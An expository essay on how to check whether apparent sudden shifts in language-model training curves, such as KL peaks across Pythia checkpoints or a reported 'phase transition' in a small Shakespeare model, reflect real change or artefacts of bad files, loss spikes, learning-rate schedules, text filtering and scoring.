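*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) concludes that the file between steps 115,000 and 117,000 in the 1B series contains weights from another run. The weights at those two steps are nearly the same, and the file between them is the only one in the series exported through a different process. The fault dates from the first upload, so downloading the file again won't help.

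EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, trained the 1B model at least twice. Late in training, loss spikes corrupted an earlier version that used another 16-bit format, so the group retrained the model in bfloat16. The stray file could have come from that earlier version, but this is a guess.

A checkpoint file swapped in from another healthy run can pass an ordinary quality test, such as loss on held-out text. It would still stand out in a divergence curve, because finished Pythia models that differ only in their seed are about ten times as far apart as neighbouring checkpoints late in a run. Comparing the weights would also make the swap obvious, because separately trained networks arrange their weights very differently.

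One bad checkpoint file also affects several points on the curve. With $L=6$, the checkpoint at step 116,000 enters all twelve comparisons from 110,500 to 121,500. Wang, Tang and Qi discard every measurement whose window includes it. Someone who deletes only the file has to account for the 2,000-step gap it leaves. Missing files cause the same problem. When Kishino and colleagues did their work, the 410-million-parameter runs had no weights available at step 111,000 for seed 2, step 88,000 for seed 6 or step 40,000 for seed 9.

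Restarts are worth checking too. The public training log of Pythia 1B joins three runs. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the losses agree to within $4 \times 10^{-16}$ where the runs overlap, so the restarts evidently repeated the same training. The log of the 410-million-parameter model joins two runs at step 35,000, and their losses differ by up to 0.019 in the overlap. The difference is small, but a shift reported near that step would need a closer look.

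### Loss spikes

In an unstable run, the saved checkpoints are accurate, but the training itself has gone wrong. This happened in the two outlier runs that van der Wal and colleagues found, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy, and both finished with worse scores than the other seeds.

Kishino and colleagues found that these runs also stand out by KL divergence. At the end of training, the output distributions of seeds 3 and 4 were much further from those of the other seeds than the other seeds' distributions were from one another. The divergences among the healthy runs had a mean of 0.12 bits per byte and a standard deviation of only 0.007, so even a mildly abnormal run should be noticeable.

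The test of skipping a checkpoint doesn't distinguish learning from lasting damage caused by a spike. If a spike leaves the model permanently worse, the test will correctly indicate a lasting shift, but that shift isn't a sign that the model learned something. The loss on a fixed set of text usually distinguishes the two cases, since it jumps up at a spike.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs of trouble in the weights. They calculated 14 statistics at each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 departed from this pattern long before their scores dropped. They entered the third state too early, never moved on to the fourth in the usual way, and later fell back to an earlier state.

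The sequence of states is of limited use as a warning. It predicted a run's final accuracy reliably only when it covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, and the prediction was fitted to only ten runs, two of them extreme.

Their rule for identifying outliers from final accuracy, a distance of two standard deviations from the mean, is also weak with so few runs, because outliers themselves increase the standard deviation. If eight runs had the same score and two were equally bad, the bad ones would never be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however bad they were. Comparing each run with the spread of the others is safer.

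Fehlauer and colleagues also included seed 3 among their five seeds, so four of the ten pairs used for their 410-million-parameter curve contain an unstable run. This probably makes the model look less settled late in training than it is. The unstable run can't explain the turn at step 256, because that turn also appears at the smaller sizes, where no run was an outlier.

### Warm-up and the learning rate

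Pythia's learning rate rises in a straight line for 1,430 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The earliest steps therefore change the weights much less than steps near the peak do. Adding up the learning rate, in units of its peak value, gives a rough measure of how much change was possible by step $t$ of the warm-up:

$$s(t) = \frac{t^2}{2 \times 1430}$$

| Step | Equivalent number of steps at the peak rate |
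|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 23 |
| 512 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 350 |
| 1,430 | 715 |
| 2,000 | about 1,285 |

Fehlauer and colleagues saw almost no change between seeds in the first 16 steps and suggest that the learning-rate schedule may be the cause. Together, those 16 steps amount to less than a tenth of one step at the peak rate.

Stretching the time axis can't explain the turn at step 256, where the divergence between seeds stops falling and starts to rise, because stretching can't turn a fall into a rise. The warm-up could still affect when the turn happens and how sharp it looks. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the three smallest models had the same learning rates but converged to different degrees, so the schedule can't be the only influence.

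After the warm-up, change slows as the learning rate falls. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked the models' internal representations of linguistic information and found that the rate of change peaked around step 2,000, then declined roughly in line with the learning rate schedule.

Dividing the learning rate out of the divergence curve overcorrects. For small changes, KL should vary with the square of the learning rate. On Pythia's schedule, that would make typical values about twenty times as high in the first 50,000 steps as in the last 50,000, but the medians that Kishino and colleagues measured differ by a factor of only six. It is better to plot the learning rate beneath the divergence curve, then plot the curve again with $s(t)$ as the horizontal axis. If a bend disappears on the second plot, the schedule probably caused it.

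The most direct test is to train with a different schedule. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out*, training 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens from the same starting weights. Three of the runs differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the final matrix that converts the network's internal state into logits. With a higher rate, information already present in the internal state showed up in the outputs sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. So when the outputs shift can depend on how fast the readout learns.

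Pythia's readout reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, mostly during the warm-up. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B rates "is" as more likely than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues passed the same internal state through the finished model's readout, "are" became more likely. In a fourth small run, they halved the warm-up to 715 steps. A researcher who suspects that the warm-up is causing an early shift can use a similar run to check whether the timing of the shift changes with the length of the warm-up.

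### Texts that jump

A few texts can also produce a peak. Kishino and colleagues scored each of their 10,000 texts by its largest change in log-probability between neighbouring checkpoints, over all model sizes and all steps after the warm-up. They then removed the 300 highest-scoring texts. The top-scoring text was a meaningless string that repeated "028a28a0".

There is a good argument for removing a text like that. If it has 500 tokens and the model's log-probability for each falls by 1 nat, the total change is 500 nats. The method squares this total, so this one text adds about 0.019 bits per byte to the estimate, which is more than the typical change across all 10,000 texts late in training. Repetitive strings are especially prone to this because a slight change in how strongly the model continues a pattern affects nearly every token.

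Kishino and colleagues assumed that the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints changes continuously, so they treated texts with large jumps as outliers. One jump in one model was enough to remove a text from the analysis of every model. They removed 300 texts because removing more made little difference to the curves. The filtered curves are fine for estimating typical rates of change, but they can't be evidence that training is free of sudden shifts, since the texts most likely to show one are gone.

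The model's probabilities for the repeated string really did change, though it is reasonable to call the string noise if the question is how the model handles ordinary prose. One absurd example doesn't show that the other 299 texts were equally worthless, and anyone looking for sudden shifts should read those texts first. A fairer filter would use only the text itself, not the models' scores, for instance by removing strings that compress unusually well. Plotting the removed texts as a separate curve takes almost no extra work.

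Excluding the checkpoint at step 116,000 is easier to defend because the evidence against that checkpoint comes from its weights and file history, not from the curve that excluding it makes smoother.

### Repeating the measurement with other seeds

A shift that appears at the same step in several runs is unlikely to come from a bad file or a chance instability. If every run had one false peak at a random step, a second run's peak would fall within 2,000 steps of the first only about 3.5% of the time. Runs with different seeds can still show the same artefact, though, because they usually share a learning-rate schedule, checkpoint spacing and choice of metric.

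Most of the extra Pythia seeds change both the initial weights and the order of the text. EleutherAI's model card *pythia 160m seed1* also lists three runs of the 160-million-parameter model that change only the order and three that change only the initial weights. If a shift stays at the same step when the initial weights change but moves when the order changes, particular batches of text probably caused it.

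*pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is another run of this size, with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000, so it is well suited to checking whether an early jump is still abrupt at a finer spacing. Its loss stays within 0.056 of the original model's from step 2,000 on, but the two differ by 0.287 at step 1,000, so early shifts may come at somewhat different steps in the two runs.

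Comparing runs also requires matching training data and correct step labels. Until February 2026, the files labelled as the standard 14- and 31-million-parameter Pythia models came from training on deduplicated data, according to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an undated guide to the released files. The other seeds used the full data. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds by comparing them with the original run, so at these two sizes some of the disagreement may come from the difference in data. According to the guide, some step labels in the first, archived version of Pythia are double the true number of steps.

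### A checklist for a suspicious peak

1. List the checkpoints with their true step numbers, their training data and the exact version of each file. Mark any that are missing.
2. Compare the checkpoint before the peak with the one after it, and compare the result with other pairs the same distance apart.
3. If the outputs return to normal, measure the weight distances on both sides of the odd checkpoint and its loss on held-out text. Exclude it only if something other than the output curve shows a fault.
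4. If the outputs don't return, look in the training log for a loss spike or a restart near that step.
5. Find the prompts or texts that contribute most to the peak, read them, and plot the curve with and without them.
6. Draw the learning rate under the curve, and plot the curve again against the accumulated learning rate.
7. Repeat the measurement on other seeds with the same data and schedule, leaving out unstable runs for reasons decided in advance.
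8. Publish the unfiltered curve next to the filtered one, with a reason for each exclusion.

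## Testing whether gradual change would give the same curve

Even after a researcher rules out bad files, loss spikes and warm-up effects, a peak can still come from a model that was changing steadily. To test for this, the researcher has to work out the curve that steady change would have produced and compare it with the real one. The idea comes from the dispute over whether all-or-nothing scoring creates "emergent" abilities.

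### How scoring turns steady progress into a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that these jumps in ability mostly reflect how it is scored (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*). Their argument applies equally well to a single training run, with training steps in place of parameters.

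They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly, so the probability $p$ of getting one token right rises smoothly too. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, a model scores a point only if all of them are right, and errors are independent. Then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^n, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx n(1-p)$$

For a ten-token answer:

| Probability of each token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
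|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one in each row, but about 70% of the rise in exact match comes in the last row. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model with an exact match of 0.001 would score zero on 100 questions about 90% of the time and seem to have no ability.

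Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by giving multiplication and addition problems to four sizes of GPT-3. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, while the number of token corrections needed to fix the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scores, exact match and one that gave a point only when the right option was the most probable. Finally, they created jumps on purpose in small image networks. The networks' reconstruction error fell smoothly, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a certain level.

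*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) provides similar evidence from training. It tracks checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks. The gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options widened gradually, and accuracy rose as it did.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to several of Schaeffer and colleagues' choices. One is scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If the right sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to a measure of arithmetic, but it matters less when measuring how much the output text changed. Berti and colleagues also point out that one of the smooth-looking accuracy plots has a logarithmic vertical axis, which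 makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared their mathematical model with the GPT-3 data only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities. This is a narrower claim than their title suggests.

### Why a divergence can peak under steady change

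Continuous measures such as probability, loss or divergence have no threshold, so they avoid the all-or-nothing problem, but they can still peak when the model is changing at a constant rate. Hong and Hong defend their reported transition by pointing to simultaneous breaks in several of these measures, including KL.

Take a prompt with two possible answers, the first with probability $p$. The network computes a logit for each answer, and the difference between them is the log-odds:

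$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $z$ rises by the same amount $\delta$ between every pair of checkpoints. The KL divergence between neighbours is then about half of $\delta^2$ times the Fisher information, by the same small-change formula that Arnold and colleagues use. As $z$ rises, $\ln p$ changes at the rate $1-p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ at the rate $-p$, so the Fisher information is

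$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^2\,p(1-p)$$

The KL between consecutive checkpoints is largest at $p=0.5$. With logit steps of $\delta=0.5$, it is 0.031 nats at $p=0.5$ and 0.006 at $p=0.95$. The curve stays above half its maximum for about seven checkpoints, while $p$ goes from 0.15 to 0.85. The same happens with a whole vocabulary. If $v_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit between two checkpoints, KL is about half the variance of $v_i$ under the model's own probabilities. It peaks when probability is divided between tokens whose logits are changing at different rates.

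With fewer saved checkpoints, the peak can shrink to a single point. Suppose the log-odds of the first answer rise by 4 between each checkpoint and the next, from −6 to −2, then to 2, then to 6. The middle step takes that answer's probability from 12% to 88%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.33 nats for that step and 0.04 for the steps on either side, so the plot shows an isolated spike even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

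Assuming that the log-odds rise at a constant speed is a simplification. If training acts directly on the two logits and the first answer is always right, the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $1-p$, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. KL is then proportional to $p(1-p)^3$ and peaks at $p=0.25$ instead of $p=0.5$. This peak doesn't mark a moment when learning sped up either, since the rise in log-odds slows throughout training.

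The divergence still correctly shows that the probabilities change fastest in the middle, but its peak is not evidence that something unusual happened inside the model at that step.

### Sharp changes in continuous measures

The log-odds can help to distinguish a sudden change from a steady one. Here are two invented runs:

| Checkpoint | Run A: probability | Run A: log-odds | Run B: probability | Run B: log-odds |
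|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.82 | 1.5 |

Both probabilities would seem to jump on a plot of a long training run. In run A, the log-odds rise by about 2 between each measurement and the next. In run B, they barely move at first and then rise by 7.6 between two consecutive measurements, so steady change is a poor explanation for run B.

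This matters for one of the most direct replies to the artefact argument. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same fifty Pythia runs as van der Wal and colleagues. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. But Baherwani and colleagues plotted probability, which makes it hard to tell a run like A from a run like B.

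Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and a head's attention pattern records how much it draws on each one. The researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, and this recovered most of the missing probability. The result is good evidence that attention patterns produced the final rise. It doesn't show that the rise in log-odds was unusually large, because a modest increase in log-odds can raise the probability a lot when a model is already close to switching. The researchers had also chosen the heads with the most effect on that prompt.

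Baherwani and colleagues' experiment on a small artificial task is stronger evidence of real abruptness. A one-layer network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on an output bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. Until the network learns which three bits matter, it can do no better than 50%. A steady change in log-odds would change the probability fastest at 50%, so the S-shaped curve can't explain the flat stretch. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right bits, the plateau disappeared.

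A flat stretch at an intermediate probability is useful evidence in language models too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities, all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. With four options, chance is 0.25, where a small change in log-odds moves the probability three-quarters as much as it does at 0.5, the point of greatest effect. Steady progress in log-odds from the start of training should therefore have been visible well before the loss reached that value.

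The turn may still have been less sharp than it looked. The horizontal axis was the loss, which falls more slowly as training goes on, so a gradual improvement late in training can look steep.

Evidence from comparisons between models is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies showed sharp transitions in loss on held-out text, both when model size varied and when the share of biographies did. They also describe an analysis of several thousand published models that found only gradual curves on all twelve benchmarks. But fitting a curve to so many different models could easily smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes.

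Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest how both sides could be right. They made 80 copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer in each, and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored almost zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more, all the copies reached about that level. The chance that a copy would succeed therefore rose gradually with the share of exam questions, even though each copy clearly belonged to one group or the other.

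The two groups also appeared in the loss, with strong statistical support, so a threshold in the scoring had not created them. Clusters in probability alone would be weaker evidence, because a single group of runs can produce them. If log-odds varied between runs in one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, only about 22% of runs would have a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The rest would be closer to 0 or 1. Loss spreads out the failures but still compresses the successes, so it makes sense to look for separate clusters in the log-odds as well.

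This result suggests that averaging training curves over seeds too early can be misleading, because a gradual model may fit the average of ten abrupt runs well even though it fits none of the individual runs.

### Longer outputs, sharper shifts

Probability can also shift more abruptly when the output is longer. Suppose a model chooses between two kinds of text, and each token adds the same amount $s$ to the log-odds of the first kind. For an output of $n$ tokens,

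$$P(\text{first kind}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ns}}$$

Let $s$ rise by 0.01 per checkpoint. To go from 12% to 88%, the total log-odds $ns$ must rise from −2 to 2, which takes $4/(0.01n)$ checkpoints:

| Length in tokens | Rise in total log-odds per checkpoint | Checkpoints to go from 12% to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 |

The change per token is the same in every row, but with 1,000 tokens, nearly the whole shift can fit between two checkpoints. Dividing KL by the length doesn't remove this effect, because the peak grows roughly as $n^2$. The peak KL per token is still about ten times as high at 100 tokens as at 10.

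In the exact-match example, by contrast, longer answers also delay the rise. A ten-token answer is right half the time once each correct token has a probability of 0.933, while a hundred-token answer reaches that rate only at 0.993. In a competition between two kinds of text, length changes only the steepness, and the halfway point stays at $s=0$. A researcher can check which pattern appears by repeating a measurement at several output lengths.

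Contributions don't always add up this way. If a model can answer in English or French, the first word may settle the language, and the remaining words add almost nothing to the choice. The probability of a French answer is then the probability of a French first word, however long the answer is. So $n$ in the formula should count only the tokens that contribute separately, and may be far smaller than the answer's length.

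Where contributions do add up, we can fairly call the underlying change gradual. The value of $s$ does not change unusually at the checkpoint where the output switches. Someone who tracked $s$ from the start could predict that checkpoint well in advance, and searching the training data just before it for a cause would probably be a waste of time.

It is equally fair to call the change in output abrupt, because the probabilities of whole texts determine what the model writes. A user who tried the hundred-token model at two points four checkpoints apart would usually get one kind of text the first time and the other kind the second. This is different from the metric artefact in which a printed answer flips because its probability goes from 0.49 to 0.51.

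Some physical transitions work in much the same way. Liquid water and steam each have a free energy per molecule, which changes smoothly with temperature. The odds between the two states depend on the difference in free energy multiplied by the number of molecules. That number is so large that even a tiny difference makes one state almost certain, so water boils at what is in practice a single temperature. Physicists count this as a genuine phase transition even though its causes change smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) describes something similar in training, where a slowly changing objective has two competing minima and the one that was higher becomes the lower.

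Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues in general terms that the dispute over metrics misses the point, since nonlinear systems can produce new behaviour from simple components. This is a good reason not to dismiss a shift just because its cause is gradual, but it doesn't help decide which reported shifts are of this kind. Barez and colleagues give a more specific example from controlled experiments, in which many attention heads gradually came to continue repeated patterns. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and together they produced a sharp change in behaviour.

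Per-token log-odds are more useful for forecasting, because they change before the output does. For a safety test, the output matters more, because a model that suddenly starts writing something harmful is a problem however gradually its logits changed. Exact match can matter for the same reason. If a program runs only when all ten tokens are right, a rise in exact match from 0.001 to 0.35 is important to anyone who wants to run it.

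### Building and testing a gradual null model

A null model is a simulated run in which nothing sudden happens. If such runs often produce a peak as sharp as the observed one, the observed peak is not evidence of a sudden change inside the generative model.

The first decision is what should change steadily. If the log-odds do, KL between neighbours is highest at $p=0.5$. But if the probability itself rises by equal amounts $\delta$, KL is about

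$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2\,p(1-p)}$$

which is lowest at $p=0.5$ and about five times as high at $p=0.95$. Both models are gradual, but where one has a peak, the other has a trough. Steady log-odds are usually the better choice, partly because the network computes logits directly and partly because this null is harder to reject. A claim that a shift was sudden should be able to survive it.

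Gradual change can also produce a peak far above the background, depending on the range of log-odds the run covers. In the two-answer model, with log-odds rising by 0.5 per checkpoint, the highest KL is about 3.5 times the median if the run goes from −5 to 5. If it goes from −10 to 10, the highest KL is the same but the median is much lower, so the ratio is about 36. A peak 20 times the median would be surprising in the first case but ordinary in the second.

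For a language model with saved logits, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose one checkpoint well before the suspected shift and one well after it. For every prompt, move each logit from its first value to its second at a constant rate, and convert the logits to probabilities at each step.
2. Add random variation between checkpoints, estimated from a quiet part of the real run or from other seeds. Without it, the simulated curve will be unrealistically smooth.
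3. Repeat the whole measurement on the simulated run. Use the real checkpoint steps, including uneven gaps, and the same prompts, output length, temperature, number of samples, numerical precision and divergence. If the real analysis pools checkpoints or filters texts, do the same here.
4. Decide in advance how to measure sharpness, for instance by the ratio of the highest KL to the median, or by the width of the peak at half its height.
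5. Simulate many runs and count how many are at least as sharp as the real one. If 4 out of 999 are, a reasonable estimate of the probability under the null is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.
6. Repeat with other gradual models, for example one in which the logits move at a rate proportional to the learning rate.

For full texts, the first step must be repeated at every token, because each new token changes the prompt for the next. Using a fixed set of texts is simpler. For other measures, the null needs a different quantity that changes steadily, such as a vocabulary that grows at a constant rate for measures based on word counts.

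A researcher who searched for a peak in the real run should also search each simulated run in the same way and keep its sharpest peak for the comparison. If a researcher looks at 27 prompts and each has a 1% chance of a false peak, the chance of at least one is 24%. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same problem with BIG-Bench, where about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families allow tens of thousands of combinations.

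Different kinds of question may also need separate null models. Zhilin Zhao points out that if performance on easy questions falls while performance on hard ones improves, the average can stay flat and then rise suddenly. A null model fitted only to the average would miss these opposing trends.

Averaging over many prompts can make a sudden change easier to establish. If log-odds rise steadily but cross zero at different times on different prompts, the KL peaks for individual prompts are spread out and their average is nearly flat. A sharp peak in the average requires many prompts to cross at about the same time, which gradual change would rarely produce. The prompts need to be varied, because twenty versions of the same question will switch together anyway.

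A result of 0.005 is evidence against the null model tested, but it doesn't rule out other forms of gradual change. The logits may have moved smoothly but faster for several thousand steps, and a different null model could reproduce that. If no plausible null model comes close to the observed curve, the next step is to repeat that stretch of training with more checkpoints.

A good match between the null and real curves is also limited evidence. The real curve then gives no reason to believe in a sudden change, but a smooth average can still hide many small abrupt changes.

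## Checking a reported cusp in a small transformer

The null model for one reported transition is simple enough to work out by hand. Hong and Hong trained a very small language model on Shakespeare and found that several statistics of its output changed sharply at about the same point early in training. They concluded that the model had gone through something like a phase transition. Much of what they describe would also happen if the model just got more words right, but some of it would not.

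### The experiment

The model has 3.6 million parameters and writes one character at a time, choosing from 65. Its training text, Tiny Shakespeare, has about 1.1 million characters. Hong and Hong trained it with five different seeds, for 600 "epochs" each, and generated 30,000 characters at every checkpoint. They then analysed the text as follows:

1. Split it into words at spaces and punctuation.
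2. Mark a word as correct if it occurs anywhere in the training text, and as incorrect otherwise.
3. Cut the sequence of words into windows of 21 and count the correct and incorrect words in each window.
4. Compare each set of counts with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean.

They made the comparison in two ways. One was the KL divergence of the observed histogram from the fitted Poisson. The other was the index of dispersion, the variance of the counts divided by their mean:

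$$D = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

A Poisson distribution has $D=1$. If $D$ is below 1, the counts are "sub-Poisson", meaning they vary less from window to window than Poisson counts would. If $D$ is above 1, the events come in bursts.

Here "epoch" almost certainly means a single training step rather than the usual full pass through the training text. Hong (2023), in *Coherent Wave Dynamics and Language Generation of a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, trained a model of the same design on batches of 64 sequences of 128 characters, so a full pass takes about 120 batches. After 100 "epochs" the loss was still 2.45, which is far too high for a hundred passes. Joseph (2026), in *MiniGPT*, trained a model less than a quarter of the size on the same text and reached a held-out loss of 1.72 after about twelve passes. If Hong and Hong kept the 2023 batch size, their transition came about two passes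 into training.

### The case for a transition

Hong and Hong report cusps in both the dispersion and the KL divergence at steps 230 to 250, while the loss curves stay smooth. The average length of correct words rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. The number of different incorrect words peaks near step 250 and then falls sharply. They also tracked the word "you" and found that the fragment "yo" appears briefly, then the full word becomes common as "y" and "yo" decline.

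Hong and Hong most emphasise a "flip" in the dispersion. Early in training, correct words are close to Poisson and incorrect words are sub-Poisson, and by the end this pattern has reversed. They interpret this as correct words becoming regular and structured while errors become rare, independent accidents.

They argue that a metric artefact can't explain the results, because several continuous measures change together, on a linear time axis and in all five seeds. They also point to signs that the model gets worse before it gets better. In physics, a system may have to cross an energy barrier to get from one stable state to another, and they think something similar happens here.

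### Twenty-one words, each right or wrong

Suppose that there is no structure at all, and each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then follows a binomial distribution, with mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The number of incorrect words has the same variance and a mean of $21(1-p)$. Therefore

$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1-p, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = p$$

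As $p$ rises from near 0 to near 1, the dispersion of correct words falls from 1 towards 0 and that of incorrect words rises from 0 towards 1. This flip requires only that the model get more words right.

The KL divergence changes in the same way. The values below do not come from Hong and Hong's paper. They are a separate calculation, based on the method as the paper describes it:

| Share of words correct, $p$ | $D$, correct | $D$, incorrect | KL from Poisson, correct (nats) | KL from Poisson, incorrect (nats) |
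|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.89 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 2.45 | 0 |

The Poisson distribution is a poor reference for common events because it has no upper limit. With a mean of 18.9, it puts more than a quarter of its probability on counts above 21, which can't occur in a window of 21 words. It works well for rare events, and *Entropy and the Law of Small Numbers* gives general bounds on how far the distribution of such counts can be from Poisson. The number of correct or incorrect words in a window is therefore approximately Poisson when such words are rare.

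The slope of the KL curve matters too. Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*, give an expansion for the KL between a binomial and a Poisson with the same mean. Its leading term is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx -\frac{p + \ln(1-p)}{2}$$

This approximation is accurate for small and moderate $p$ but not near $p=1$, so the values in the table come from the full sum. The slope of the leading term is $p/(2(1-p))$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 4.5 at $p=0.9$. If $p$ rose at a constant rate and then levelled off, the KL for correct words would stay low, climb steeply and then stay high. Hong and Hong describe a curve of roughly this shape.

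Hong and Hong's data from step 0 support the null model. Joseph's untrained model had a loss near 4.20, about what a uniform guess among 65 characters gives ($\ln 65 \approx 4.17$), so if Hong and Hong sampled from the model's probabilities, its first words were close to random strings. They found that the counts of incorrect words were already sub-Poisson at step 0. They attribute this to repeated short fragments, but random strings would give the same result, because nearly every window would contain 20 or 21 incorrect words.

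### What the two dispersion curves add up to

Part of the argument holds even if the words aren't independent. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and have exactly the same variance. Whatever the text looks like,

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}}{D_{\text{incorrect}}} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is now the observed share of correct words. The two dispersion curves must cross when half the words are correct. The crossing therefore can't be evidence about how the words are arranged.

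Physicists have met the same problem with light. Sperling, Vogel and Agarwal (2012), in *Sub-binomial light*, considered detectors that click when light arrives but can't count photons. With $N$ detectors there can be at most $N$ clicks, and ordinary laser light produces binomial counts. The usual test, which compares the counts with a Poisson distribution, then wrongly suggests a quantum effect. Hong and Hong themselves compare sub-Poisson word counts to a quantum effect in photons. Sperling and colleagues replaced the usual test with

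$$Q_B = \frac{N\sigma^2}{\mu(N-\mu)} - 1$$

which is zero for a binomial distribution, whatever the value of $p$. For word windows, $N=21$, and a little algebra gives

$$D_{\text{correct}} + D_{\text{incorrect}} = Q_B + 1$$

Anyone with the two published curves can therefore test the null model by adding them. If the words are independent, the sum is 1. A sum above 1 means that correct words cluster in some windows and incorrect words in others, and a sum below 1 means that they are spread more evenly than chance. The test also works on curves averaged over seeds.

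Hong and Hong describe one of the two curves as close to 1 before and after the transition. Taken literally, this leaves little room for the two curves to sum to less than 1, and so for any hidden regularity. If the other curve was well above zero at the same time, the words were clustered.

Even a sum below 1 would need careful interpretation, because the binomial formula assumes that every word has the same chance of being correct, and short words are easier than long ones. *Sub-Poisson-Binomial Light* (2016) extends the test to detectors with unequal chances. Suppose every window had ten easy words, each correct with probability 0.9, and eleven hard words, each correct with probability 0.1. The variance would be 1.9, compared with 5.2 for a binomial with the same mean, even though no word had influenced any other.

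### How many separate pieces of evidence?

Hong and Hong stress that the dispersion and the KL divergence measure different things, so cusps in both are stronger evidence than a cusp in one. The two measures differ in general because KL depends on the whole shape of the histogram. But if the counts are binomial, $p$ determines both, and KL is approximately $(D-1-\ln D)/2$. A sudden change in $p$ would then produce a sudden change in all four curves, for correct and incorrect words alike, so their agreement would count as only one piece of evidence.

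Average word length and vocabulary come from the same generated text and the same marking of words as $p$, though $p$ alone does not determine them. Random strings of letters average about five characters here, because 52 of the 65 characters are letters. Almost no random five-letter strings are real words, so the few correct words are mostly one or two letters long. Splitting at punctuation also adds fragments to the list of correct words, such as "o" and "er" from "o'er". An average of 1.5 characters is therefore roughly what random guessing would produce, and the average rises as the model starts to spell longer words correctly.

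The marking also weakens the answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. Dispersion and KL are continuous, but they are computed from counts that rely on an all-or-nothing judgement of each word. Steady progress on single characters could therefore look like a jump in whole words, including "you", as it can with exact match on long answers.

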